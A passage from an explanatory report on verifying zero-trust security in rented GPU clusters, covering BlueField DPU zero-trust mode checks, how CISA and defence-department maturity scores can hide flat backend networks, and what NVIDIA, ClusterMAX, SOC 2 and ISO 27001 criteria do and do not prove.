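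This is defensible if zero-trust mode was on throughout the previous tenancy, since the tenant should have had no way to write to the card. It's much weaker if the card spent any of that time in its default mode. Modified software can report the version number the operator expects, so comparing versions may not catch it. Secure boot, which makes a card refuse unsigned software when it starts, would help, but NVIDIA leaves it off by default in NICo.

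A provider can clean the card separately. NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes how to store "golden images", known good copies of the card's firmware and Arm software, in a BMC's permanent memory. A tenant can ask the provider when it last reinstalled the firmware and software on the server's card, and whether the previous tenant could have written to the card.

### Reading the mode from the host

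A tenant with administrator rights can check the mode without the provider's help. NVIDIA publishes a query for the host's command line that reads a setting named `INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE`. There are three possible results:

| Reading on the host | Mode | Does the card trust the host? |
|---|---|---|
| `DISABLED(1)` | NIC mode | Yes |
| `ENABLED(0)`, without a read-only mark | DPU mode | Yes |
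| `ENABLED(0)`, marked `RO` for read-only | DPU mode with zero trust | No |

"ENABLED" means only that the Arm cores control the adapter, which is also true in the default mode, so the part that matters is the read-only mark. Without that mark, the host's administrator can by default switch the card to NIC mode, which, after a reset, turns off the cores that run the operator's rules.

Some other ways of checking the mode don't distinguish zero trust from the default. The host's start-up menu shows only whether the Arm cores are enabled, and the mode field in the card's BMC contains either "DpuMode" or "NicMode". A provider could therefore send a customer a screenshot of "DpuMode" in good faith when the card might still trust the host completely.

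The read-only mark doesn't show which of the five restrictions are on, but the operator can check four of them by running a fuller query from the card's Arm cores. NVIDIA's sample output from an unrestricted card shows the level as `PRIVILEGED` and `FALSE` beside each of four entries, such as `disable_rshim`. `FALSE` means that the restriction is off and the host still has the access. A fully restricted card should show `TRUE` for all four. The query doesn't cover firmware flashing, so the operator has to look up that permission in the card's BMC.

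Closing RShim takes effect only after a power cycle, and the BMC keeps pending and current settings at separate addresses. An operator who reads back the pending settings will see every changed card as restricted, even if none of the servers has been power-cycled. The evidence should come from the current settings, read after the power cycle.

Nanos and colleagues checked more directly by looking for the RShim connection itself from inside the tenant's environment. If it's there, the host has a management path to the card, whatever the settings show. A tenant should make both checks on every card in every server, because one card being set correctly doesn't mean the others are. Neither check can rule out that an earlier tenant altered the card. Ruling that out would take signed evidence from the hardware.

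### What a pass proves and what it leaves untested

A card that passes with all five restrictions on supports only the claim that a tenant with administrator rights on the server can't manage the server's BlueField card from the host. This protection is worth having, and the "assume breach" principle requires it of an enforcement point.

NVIDIA's "zero-trust mode" covers much less than zero trust in NIST's sense. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026), a deployment guide, describes the host as untrusted "towards the data center network" and the card as a barrier between the host and that network. Checking whether the barrier has good rules requires a separate test. In the guide's test, administrators create a "red" and a "blue" network across four servers and confirm that traffic can't cross between them. Servers inside the red network can still communicate with each other.

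Zero-trust mode might not stop a job from stealing a checkpoint by using another user's ID number, because the job needs the storage server and the network card has to allow the connection. Checking that the mode is on doesn't show whether each job has its own identity, or whether anything controls which files each job can open. Storage needs separate tests, in which a job from one project requests another project's file and should be refused.

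The check usually doesn't cover the backend network either. NVIDIA assigns isolation to DPUs on the frontend Ethernet, to a fabric manager that sets partition keys on InfiniBand, and to a third controller on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's documents don't quite agree about Ethernet backends. The FAQs describe tenant isolation there as "part of a future release", while *Key Capabilities* lists partitioning as something NICo already does, so a buyer should ask to see it working. NVIDIA doesn't support zero-trust mode on a SuperNIC in its default NIC mode, so zero-trust mode can't fill the gap there.

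BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, narrows this gap by having a BlueField-4 DPU also manage the backend adapters through dedicated connections. NVIDIA writes that the DPU controls all network traffic into and out of the node "for the first time". Operators of older systems therefore can't use a correctly locked DPU as evidence about their backend.

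Zero-trust mode also does not restrain the provider's staff. They keep every power over the card that the tenant loses, and anyone with the right credentials for the card's BMC can lift the restrictions. If an AI laboratory rents whole servers partly to keep the operator away from its model weights, a pass on this check should reassure it only about other tenants. To judge the risk from the operator, the laboratory has to find out who holds the BMC credentials, whether changing a card's mode requires two people, and whether it will see a record of the change.

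## How maturity models score zero trust and what the scores hide

Executives and customers tend to ask how far an organisation has got with zero trust overall, which the settings of one network card can't show. The usual way to answer is with a maturity model, a published series of stages that describes what an organisation does at each one. Someone compares the organisation with the descriptions and reports the closest match. The US government has two such models, one for civilian agencies and one for the armed forces.

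### CISA's five pillars and four stages

The civilian model comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps federal agencies defend their systems. Version 2.0 of CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities apply to all five: visibility and analytics (seeing what happens), automation and orchestration (having software do the routine work), and governance (setting and enforcing policies).

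Each pillar has four or five functions of its own, such as network segmentation or data encryption, and CISA describes every function at four stages. At the Traditional stage, people configure systems by hand and set an account's privileges only when they create the account. Automation starts at the Initial stage. At the Advanced stage, privileges change with the assessed risk, and controls are coordinated across pillars. At the Optimal stage, software grants just-in-time access to only the resource needed, and monitoring is continuous.

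For a cluster, the most relevant rows are in the network and workload pillars:

| Function | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | Large zones with few restrictions inside them | Isolation for critical workloads | Small perimeters around more machines and applications | Small perimeters throughout, and connections that open only when a service needs them |
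| Traffic encryption | Very little | Starts to cover all traffic to internal applications | All "applicable" traffic, internal and external | As Advanced, with least privilege for managing the keys |
| Network monitoring | Mostly at the boundary | Looks for known signs of intrusion | Looks for anomalies in every environment | Covers communication on all networks and links the evidence automatically |
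| Access to applications | Local permissions and fixed attributes | Context, such as the device's condition, starts to count for each request | Automated decisions with more context, expiry and least privilege | Continuous authorisation that considers behaviour |
| Deployment of code | Ad hoc | A formal pipeline with access controls | Developers lose access to production | Administrators lose access too, and changes come only through redeployment |

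At the Traditional stage, a server running a training job can reach every other server in its zone, while at the Optimal stage it can reach only what the job needs, and only while the job runs. The requirements in the deployment row are also hard for a research cluster to meet, because people there are used to logging in to a node to find out why a run crashed.

### The defence department's 152 activities

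The Department of Defense (DoD) uses a checklist of 152 activities, grouped into 45 capabilities under seven pillars. The checklist has seven pillars because it counts automation and visibility separately. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) lists 91 of the activities under the "target" level, which is the department's minimum, and 61 under the "advanced" level.

In the current list, each target activity has a description, one or more outcomes and an end state. DoD added the end states because people had asked what the activities in the first version were supposed to accomplish. DoD left the advanced activities for a later revision.

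Activity 5.2.3, a target-level activity, concerns the separation of network traffic. It requires organisations to split traffic, physically or logically, into a control plane, a management plane and a data plane. It has five outcomes:

1. The department's central offices provide guidance on segmentation.
2. The organisation has segmented its network using IPv6 or VLANs.
3. The network automatically reports on its own operation.
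4. Someone controls the configuration across the whole enterprise.
5. The network feeds the tools that collect alerts and automate responses.

The end state goes further. Organisations segment their traffic so as to limit the scope of an attack, isolate incidents and prevent lateral movement.

Most of the outcomes can be checked in a configuration file, but the end state can't. Suppose a military laboratory puts its GPU cluster's management ports on one VLAN and the jobs' traffic on another. It could achieve all five outcomes while a thousand nodes could still contact each other inside the jobs' VLAN. An intruder on one node could try to break into the other 999, yet a tracker that counts finished activities would show 5.2.3 as done. Other activities on the list require finer segmentation, but completing 5.2.3 doesn't by itself show that its end state has been reached.

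The checkpoint example shows a similar gap. At the target level, the only outcome of the activity on access policy for stored data is that the organisation has developed a policy. Automated, fine-grained enforcement comes in the next activity in the series, at the advanced level. Other target activities do restrict who can use an application's data, so a laboratory at the target level might well refuse a job that requests another project's checkpoint, but the finished checklist wouldn't prove that it does.

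### The NSA's guidelines and the 2027 deadline

The National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges the 152 activities in five phases. Discovery, Phase One and Phase Two lead to the target level, and Phases Three and Four lead to the advanced level. Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* counts 36 preparatory activities in Phase One and 41 in Phase Two, which begins to integrate the main zero trust products. That leaves 14 target-level activities for Discovery. The guidelines that the NSA completed in January 2026 cover only the three target-level phases.

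The target level is due by 30 September 2027, the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The advanced level is due by fiscal 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). The 2027 date still stood in late November 2026, when *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reported a speech by Lieutenant General Paul Stanton. Stanton runs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates the military's shared networks. He asked his audience whether anyone had operated a zero trust environment, and called the work "non-trivial". He said that giving such a system to a military command without training people to run it was "a dream".

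Some basic parts were still missing. Mitchell (2026) reported in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that, with less than eleven months to go, DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype of its system for managing identities and credentials, which it calls the "critical first layer" of the department's zero trust architecture. Progress has also been uneven. MeriTalk quotes Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, as saying "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did".

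*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) discusses a reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, alongside the approaching zero trust deadline. A breach alone is weak evidence against a zero trust programme, since the design assumes that breaches will happen. How far the intruders got would be much better evidence.

### An "Advanced" score with a flat network

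CISA's stages have names, but people who must report progress every month often want a number or a grade. The US Food and Drug Administration turned CISA's criteria into a monthly letter grade, and GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Model Helps FDA, CFPB in Zero Trust Journey* quotes an official who put the grade at "B or C". The simplest way to get a number is to score the stages from 1 for Traditional to 4 for Optimal, then average the scores.

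Here is how that might go for a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPU nodes:

| Pillar | What the assessor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Engineers log in with phishing-resistant tokens, and the system keeps rechecking them | 4 |
| Devices | The operator continuously verifies the software on laptops and nodes | 4 |
| Networks | Any node can contact any other over the backend, without encryption | 1 |
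| Applications and workloads | Software decides each request for access, and access expires | 3 |
| Data | A storage gateway checks which project a job belongs to | 3 |

The scores add up to 15, so the average is 3.0, and the operator can report that its cluster is "Advanced".

Suppose an intruder takes over one node through a poisoned software package and requests another project's checkpoint. The storage gateway refuses, as expected from its score of 3. The intruder then turns to the backend, where they can reach every other node. If one of those nodes runs a service with a known flaw, the intruder can take it over, wait for the other project's job to start there, and request the checkpoint again with that job's genuine credential. The gateway allows this second request, and it has worked correctly both times. The operator would be relying on device monitoring, which might catch the intruder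 in the meantime.

Averaging lets a high score for a strong login system offset a low score for an open network, but strong login doesn't stop this attack, because the intruder never logs in. Averaging also treats the steps between stages as equal. CISA tells agencies to expect effort and benefits to increase significantly as they progress, so moving from stage 1 to stage 2 isn't worth the same as moving from stage 3 to stage 4.

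Averaging can also happen inside a pillar, where it's harder to notice. If the same cluster has a well-segmented frontend network that deserves a 4, an assessor might average that with the backend's 1 and give the network pillar 2.5. This raises the overall score to 3.3. The backend network is still flat, but a reader who sees only the five pillar scores can't tell that it scored a 1.

### 90% coverage and none of the cluster

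A coverage figure can be correct and still mislead. A company with 9,000 office laptops and 1,000 GPU nodes might enroll every laptop, but none of the nodes, in the system that checks a device's condition before granting access. Its overall coverage would be 90%, even though coverage would be zero in the cluster where it keeps its model weights.

The company can raise its coverage figure without changing anything on the nodes. If it buys and enrols another 10,000 laptops, coverage rises to 95%. If it classifies the nodes as specialised equipment outside the programme, coverage reaches 100%. But at $2,000 for a laptop and $300,000 for a node, the original 9,000 enrolled devices account for less than 6% of what the company spent on hardware.

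CISA's definition of a device includes servers and their firmware, so the cluster's nodes should count. But at the Advanced stage, an agency has to enforce compliance on only "most devices and virtual assets", and 90% qualifies. The Advanced stage also calls for automated monitoring of "all standard user devices", with desktops, laptops, phones and tablets as the examples. That requirement extends to every device on the network only at the Optimal stage. A company could therefore meet both Advanced descriptions with its whole cluster unenrolled.

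The defence department's count can also be measured against two totals. An organisation that finishes all 91 target-level activities has done 100% of the target level and 60% of the full list of 152. The two totals are easy to mix up. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* describes the 2027 goal as "91 of the 152 target activities", although only 91 of the 152 are at the target level.

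### Average, minimum or weighted by assets

Suppose the network in the same company's offices is at stage 4 and the one in its cluster at stage 1. An assessor who wants one score for the network pillar could calculate it in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the two networks | (4 + 1) ÷ 2 | 2.5 |
| Weighted by number of devices | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 | 3.7 |
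| Weighted by likely loss, with 80% of it in the cluster | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.6 |
| Minimum | The lower of 4 and 1 | 1 |

So the company's network could be nearly Optimal or barely past Traditional, depending on a choice that a summary slide may not mention.

Weighting by number of devices is the worst choice for an AI company, because a cluster concentrates a lot of value in relatively few machines. Weighting by likely loss is much better in principle, but someone has to estimate the 80%, and that person may have a stake in the answer. Purchase prices are easier to verify but can badly misstate risk. Losing a cluster administrator's $2,000 laptop may be more dangerous than losing any single node.

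The minimum is the hardest score to inflate, and it suits the assume breach principle because an intruder can look for the weakest part. But one old printer could keep a whole company at 1, because printers and networking equipment may, as CISA notes, offer few options for authentication. A company that has isolated 900 of its 1,000 nodes may score no better than one that hasn't started. A minimum of 1 also doesn't show whether an intruder could reach anything valuable from the weak part.

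The most informative single score for judging a claim about a cluster is probably the lowest score across the cluster's own networks and pillars, reported with the share of nodes it covers. The office should get a separate score. A score weighted by likely loss is more useful for deciding where a company should spend its next million dollars, because it rises with partial progress in the areas where likely losses are largest.

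### What auditors found about coverage

Government audits suggest that many organisations don't know the total against which their progress should be measured. In *Cybersecurity* (November 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. By August 2026, only five agencies had fully addressed the selected federal guidance. The White House budget office had originally told agencies to meet its zero trust objectives by the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies blamed limited staff and funding, among other things.

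GAO recommended that three departments, including CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, use CISA's model to document the maturity levels of their high-value assets and high-impact systems. It also recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services identify the assets in its IT environment as it writes a department-wide plan. Until the department identifies those assets, it can only guess what percentage of them its programme covers.

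The audits of the armed forces have a similar limitation. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 4 of the 24 defence business IT programmes it reviewed had no plan to implement zero trust by the 2027 deadline. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found in April that the department had generally complied with its legal duty to produce a zero trust strategy but hadn't finished the policies specific to areas such as operational technology and weapon systems.

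These figures measure plans and policies, not the share of machines that zero trust protects. An agency may have enforced very little of an excellent plan, or may have already isolated its most important systems while its plan is incomplete. GAO notes that agencies continue to implement zero trust on their systems despite the gaps in their plans. For an AI cluster, an operator could get more useful figures by counting how many nodes require authentication from each other and how many jobs run under their own identity.

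### Where the models fit a cluster badly

Both models are easiest to apply to a person opening an application on a laptop. CISA's authentication row progresses from passwords to phishing-resistant tokens that the system continually rechecks. That protects an engineer well, but a training job can't authenticate with a token that someone has to touch.

Most requests in a cluster come from jobs and other programs, which often run under service accounts, accounts that belong to software instead of a person. Both models include such "non-person entities" under identity. The defence department's model requires them to authenticate with two of three factors: something they know, something they possess, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. A job could meet this requirement with a password and a cryptographic key, but if both are files on the same server, an intruder with administrator rights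 can copy them together, so the second factor adds little protection. A short-lived credential tied to one job and one server would help more, though an assessor who looks for multi-factor login might not give it credit.

The backend network fits even less well. Activity 5.2.3 specifies IPv6 or VLAN segmentation and NetFlow, a common format for records of internet-protocol traffic. An assessor could reasonably accept InfiniBand's partition keys in place of VLANs. The traffic records are a bigger problem, because accelerators can exchange data over InfiniBand without using the internet protocol, and the usual collection tools may record none of it. The department's micro-segmentation capability applies to "virtualized and/or cloud environments", so a laboratory that owns a bare-metal cluster could argue that it's exempt.

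CISA's qualifiers create similar loopholes. At the Advanced stage, an agency encrypts "all applicable" traffic. An operator that considers encryption too slow for its backend traffic could declare that traffic not applicable and still claim the stage. The operator may be right about the speed, but a reader of the score should know about the exception.

CISA's "accessible applications" function could reward the wrong change, because an agency advances in it by moving mission-critical applications from private networks to the public internet, with access for authorised users. This makes much more sense for an expenses system that staff need at home than for the scheduler of a GPU cluster, which few people need to reach from outside. CISA limits the requirement to applicable applications, so a careful assessor would leave the scheduler out.

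CISA also acknowledges that its model generally assumes a single administrative domain, with one organisation in charge of everything. A GPU cloud has at least two, the operator's and the tenant's. The operator can give itself a 4 for its switches and the tenant can do the same for its jobs, while nobody scores the network card through which the tenant might reach the operator's controls.

The defence department already accepts that one list won't suit every kind of system. It wrote separate lists of 84 target and 21 advanced outcomes for operational technology, the equipment that runs services such as water and power. Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in its zero trust office, told DefenseScoop that such equipment can't easily be shut down during an attack, because that would achieve what the attacker wanted. There is a good case for giving GPU clusters their own list too. Their machines are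 unusually valuable, their fastest network uses uncommon protocols, and an inspection tool that slows every packet could ruin a training run.

### Guides to progress, not certificates

CISA has a fair answer to much of this, because it calls its model "a general guide" and warns against treating it as a strict set of requirements. The model is meant to let an agency find its weak areas, spread the cost of improvement over several years and advance at a different pace in each pillar. The hypothetical cluster's five scores serve that purpose well as long as nobody averages them, since the operator can see a 1 beside four higher scores and know where to spend next. An agency can also use the model without an overall score. A separate GAO report on the Secret Service tabulates the agency's self-assessment on 31 functions of CISA's model.

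A model used to certify clusters would need much more exact wording, with thresholds where CISA writes "most" and "begins to". That would make cheating harder, but it would also make the model harder to apply to unforeseen kinds of systems. Agencies might also stop improving their security once they had passed.

The same argument is weaker for the defence department. The NSA describes its phases as modular and "not doctrinal", so organisations may rearrange them, but the 2027 deadline is much firmer. Resnick called the department's deadlines "lines in the sand" and promised to hold people accountable for them. Accountability probably speeds up the work, but it also gives managers who are running late a reason to choose the easiest interpretation of each activity. Attack tests can correct for this. For example, DISA's Thunderdome architecture passed 152 zero trust exercises in April 2025,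 according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*.

CISA didn't design its maturity model to support a GPU cloud's claim to be "Advanced." A customer can still learn something from the claim by asking for each pillar's score for the cluster alone, the number of nodes behind each score, and a list of whatever the assessor treated as not applicable. The customer should also ask who did the scoring, because an operator can complete the whole assessment without an outside auditor seeing the cluster.

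## What auditors ask of an AI cluster and what each kind of proof is worth

An outside auditor needs criteria that the operator didn't write and evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word. Several organisations now publish criteria for AI clusters. These cover hardware in much more detail than CISA's model does, including BMCs and InfiniBand keys. They're weaker on proof, because they mostly describe what an operator should have, not how an auditor would check whether the operator has it.

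### NVIDIA's 22 security items

NVIDIA wrote its requirements for AI clouds as a customer that rents GPU capacity, and published them as a reference for the rest of the industry. Version 2.2, from April 2026, contains 22 numbered security items covering logins, job identities, encryption keys, tenant separation, the management network, audit logs, and wiping machines between tenants.

Each requirement has a column for test details, and NVIDIA's *Appendix* explains the entries. A number refers to a test in a public suite on GitHub. "TBD" means the test is on the suite's roadmap, and "add" means NVIDIA still has to put it on the roadmap. "INFO" marks a requirement that the suite can't test or currently won't test.

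None of the 22 security items has a number. Eleven are marked "add" (two are also marked "INFO"), and the other eleven are marked only "INFO". Isolation between tenants and encryption with mutual authentication on all traffic, the two items that matter most for zero trust, are both marked "add". The suite does have a test for moving a network address between servers, which should take less than ten seconds.

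The nearest thing to a security test is the "Tenant Isolation" item in the networking chapter, which has three numbered tests and requires hard separation of BMC, user and storage traffic. That wording doesn't require tenants to be separated from each other. An operator could satisfy it by putting every BMC on one network, all storage on another and all tenants' jobs on a third, even if any tenant could contact any other. The tests may check more than the wording requires, so an auditor should read the test scripts before relying on a pass.

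An auditor should also ask where the tests ran. NVIDIA offers the suite to software vendors that want NVIDIA to validate their products for use by its cloud partners, so a pass may come from a vendor's software in a validation environment rather than from the cluster a customer is about to rent.

Some of the "INFO" items are still useful. One requires the operator to state which technology enforces its network rules and where that technology sits in a packet's path. A script can't easily check the answer, but an auditor can by reading the rules on the named device.

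### ClusterMAX and the lists of risks

ClusterMAX is a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, its staff combine hands-on tests with a review of documents and feedback from customers. The full criteria are reproduced in vCluster's *The Platform Layer That Upgrades Your ClusterMAX™ Score*, a guide from a company that sells software for separating Kubernetes tenants. It lists 19 criteria under security:

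- One requires isolation between tenants that is stronger than containers.
- Five concern container escapes. They name three flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, and call for automatic updates and early, confidential notice of new flaws.
- Five concern the network, including VLANs or partition keys for each tenant.
- Eight concern certificates and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in.

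The network criteria go beyond partition keys because partitions separate tenants only as long as nobody can rewrite them. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) explain in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that InfiniBand's management key protects the fabric's configuration from unauthorised changes, and that its subnet manager key prevents someone from setting up a rival controller. They found that few people in the industry knew about these keys.

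The ratings have two limits as evidence. They are relative, so "Gold" means that a provider is better than most competitors, not that it meets every criterion. Providers also had time to prepare. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) sent out their questions for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* on 6 August, nearly six weeks before testing ended. Some providers learned of critical flaws from the questions and rushed to patch them. That was good for their customers, but a cluster just patched for a test is weak evidence of how the provider normally operates. The testers tried to correct for this by penalising late handovers and interviewing more than 140 users about what was actually in service.

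Lava Labs ranked ten risks, mainly by severity. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reproduces the list. The top five are compromised firmware, weak networks and interconnects, unsafe sharing and reuse of machines, insecure management networks, and supply chain attacks. These are below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. Slow patching ranks last because it is the easiest to detect and fix. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guides to software security, has its own *Top 10 Neocloud & AI Data Center Security Risks*.

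### The criteria side by side

| Part of the cluster | NVIDIA, version 2.2 | ClusterMAX | Lava Labs' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts and containers | At most one virtual machine per GPU node | Isolation stronger than containers; patched toolkit | Unsafe sharing and reuse (no. 3) |
| Backend network | Isolation between tenants; encryption and mutual authentication | VLANs or partition keys; keys that protect the fabric's management | Weak networks and interconnects (no. 2) |
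| Storage | Separate resources for each tenant; encryption of stored data | Access by role | Insecure handling of data (no. 7) |
| Management network and BMCs | A dedicated network, entered only through a hardened gateway | No security criterion | Insecure management (no. 4) |
| Firmware | Signed, checked at start-up, and restored to a known good state between tenants | A question in 2025 about whether it was up to date | Compromised firmware (no. 1) |
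| Audit logs | Kept for 30 days | Kept for 90 days, with the person and action recorded | No separate risk |
| Certificates | SOC 2 | SOC 2, ISO 27001 and others | Certification gaps and poor transparency (no. 8) |
| Power and cooling systems | No security item | Temperature, as a matter of reliability | Insecure facility systems (no. 6) |

NVIDIA's row on BMCs describes a perimeter, because it specifies who may enter the management network but not what one BMC may do to another. NVIDIA's separate requirement for mutual authentication would fill this gap if operators applied it to the management network. Storage has a similar gap, since NVIDIA requires unrestricted routing between all storage hosts, presumably for speed. Open routing is compatible with zero trust if every host authenticates every connection. Security between BMCs and between storage hosts therefore depends heavily on the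 authentication requirement, which has no test.

Neither NVIDIA's version 2.2 nor the ClusterMAX list covers which mode an operator's BlueField cards run in, although the default mode trusts the host. The ClusterMAX testers have since added that default to their published examples of bad design, as Nanos and colleagues describe.

The criteria also offer weak protection against theft between one tenant's jobs. For home directories, NVIDIA asks for a shared file system that controls access by user and group numbers, but an intruder with administrator rights on a host can often use another user's numbers. NVIDIA also wants to be able to turn on "root-squash", which stops a host's administrator from acting as administrator on the file server but not from posing as an ordinary user who owns a checkpoint.

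An audit of the file system afterwards might not reveal the theft, because copying a checkpoint only involves reading it. NVIDIA wants its high-speed storage to record who creates, renames or deletes files and directories, but doesn't list reading a file among those actions.

NVIDIA requires short-lived credentials for jobs, and ClusterMAX includes role-based access to storage, so an operator that meets both sets of criteria can refuse a job's request for another project's checkpoint. But neither set requires the operator to demonstrate such a refusal. Neither requires a count of the machines that an intruder could take over from one node, which is the most relevant figure under the "assume breach" principle.

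### Criteria from companies with something to sell

NVIDIA is both a customer of GPU clouds and their main supplier. It has good reason to want strict security because its own work runs on the rented machines, but as a supplier it has less reason to publish a requirement that many of its buyers would fail, or one that draws attention to an awkward default in its own cards. There's no evidence that this shaped the requirements, and some of them are neutral, such as the one that lets an operator enforce its network rules with hardware firewalls, software or DPUs, as long as it specifies which.

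A more obvious problem with ClusterMAX is that its isolation criterion names a commercial product. In mid-2026, the criterion read "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". vCluster (2026) promptly advertised this in a post titled *ClusterMAX Named vCluster as a Security Requirement*. The post says that the wording "is not an example", but the words "or similar" make it one. It also counts 87 of the 142 ClusterMAX criteria as "addressed", including some that rely on features still on the company's roadmap or on other companies' products.

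One entry in vCluster's guide shows how loosely a vendor can match its product to a criterion. The criterion requires a provider's SOC 2 audit and penetration tests to cover its InfiniBand or Ethernet backend. vCluster responds that outside testers have examined two of its own Kubernetes software products. Those tests provide no evidence about the security of any provider's backend network.

If a criterion names a product, a provider can also meet it by installing the product badly. For example, vCluster's software has a mode called Shared Nodes, which gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane but runs tenants' containers on the same machines. After SemiAnalysis found a provider using this mode, vCluster conceded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that Shared Nodes doesn't provide hard isolation of workloads or networks. It said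 its documentation recommends Private Nodes, which gives each tenant its own machines, but that the operator still has to put those machines on separate networks.

That answer is candid and more useful than the advertisement. It also quotes a newer version of the criterion, which rules out container-only isolation and recommends Private Nodes over Shared Nodes. The newer version is better but still names the product. A criterion could instead require that no two tenants' containers share an operating system kernel, and that a tenant's machines can't contact another tenant's on any network. An auditor could then apply the same test to any vendor's product or an operator's own software.

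None of this shows that vCluster paid for the mention. Patel and colleagues said in 2025 that SemiAnalysis's client income was not tied to particular ratings. But other vendors also use the rating to sell their products. Cisco (2026) promises "compliance with ClusterMAX" through its own security products, which is an odd claim because the rating compares providers with each other.

NIST's draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, is a more neutral source than the vendors' criteria. It covers threats from other tenants, insiders and tampered firmware. It also covers attacks on the links between data centres that train a model together, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Until NIST finishes the draft, an auditor can reasonably use the vendors' criteria as a list of things to examine, then choose the tests independently.

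### Checking a version and checking a design

The ClusterMAX testers publish a free tool that compares a cluster's software with the oldest versions free of known flaws. It runs in a few minutes, and the result is easy to understand. For example, NVIDIA fixed a serious container escape in version 1.17.8 of its Container Toolkit, so a host with an older version probably has the flaw. The tool can also run a harmless version of that exploit, which is better evidence because Linux distributions sometimes repair old software without changing its main version number.

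Nanos and colleagues describe the tool as a small part of their security analysis, which also includes interviews about architecture. They define a bad design as one where a single mistake can expose another tenant's data.

In one hypothetical cluster, every component is up to date, but only containers separate the tenants on a host. In another, the Container Toolkit is one version behind, but each tenant has its own hosts and its own network. The first cluster passes a version check and the second fails. If someone then finds a new container escape, an intruder in the first cluster can reach another tenant's data until the operator installs the fix. In the second, the same escape gives the intruder control of a host that only one tenant uses.

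Both operators should install the update. But Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that container escapes were being found nearly every month, so the first cluster would be exposed repeatedly, and its clean result applies only to the day of the test.

Auditors learn more from a version check if they repeat it. Tracking the number of days between each security bulletin and its fix for a year shows whether the operator has a working system for updates. Auditors still learn little about the design this way, and Lava Labs ranks slow patching as the lowest risk. They can easily spend most of their time on it, though, because it's the one risk they can measure with a script.

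### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Operators most often offer a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate as proof. Both involve outside auditors, but those auditors don't judge whether the network is zero trust.

Accountants write SOC 2 reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The operator's management describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and the accountant gives an opinion on them. Every report must cover security, and the operator chooses whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

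ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses which offices, services and systems the certificate covers, assesses its own risks and decides how to treat them. It compares its measures with a reference list of controls, which includes network segregation, and may leave out a control if it records why. A certification body audits all this, normally on a three-year cycle with smaller audits every year.

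Suppose any node in an operator's 1,000-node cluster can contact any other over the backend. The operator's SOC 2 description covers the customer portal, staff accounts and the firewall. The controls require staff to log in with a second factor, managers to approve firewall changes, and departing employees to lose access within a day. The accountant samples the records, finds no exceptions and issues a clean report. The operator then lists "lateral movement on the backend" in its ISO 27001 risk register. A director accepts the risk because encryption would slow training, and the certification body finds the decision properly documented. The operator has been truthful in both audits, but any node can still contact any other over the backend.

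The documents remain useful for things that a technical test can't easily show. For example, a tenant on a rented node can't find out whether the operator removes former employees' accounts, but a Type II report may include months of samples on this. To use the report properly, a customer has to read all of it, including the system description, the exceptions, the end date and any suppliers the operator excluded, such as the owner of the building.

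The published requirements vary in scope. NVIDIA accepts a Type I report but requires it to cover security, availability and confidentiality. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) lists a Type II report, which tests controls over a period rather than on a single date, but it covers only security and availability, not confidentiality. One ClusterMAX criterion is "SOC 1 or SOC 2 Type II", which would literally allow a SOC 1 report, although SOC 1 concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting.

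ClusterMAX has a better criterion, which is that the audit and the penetration test specifically cover the backend. The quickest way to judge whether an operator's SOC 2 report is relevant to a cluster is to search its system description for "InfiniBand" or the name of the Ethernet fabric. If neither appears, the report probably contains no evidence about tenant separation on the backend.

### A ladder of proof for one control

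How much an auditor learns about a control depends on the kind of evidence. For example, an operator might claim that one tenant's hosts can't exchange traffic with another's over an InfiniBand backend. The operator could support this with anything from a sentence on a website to months of logs, and each kind can fail in a different way.

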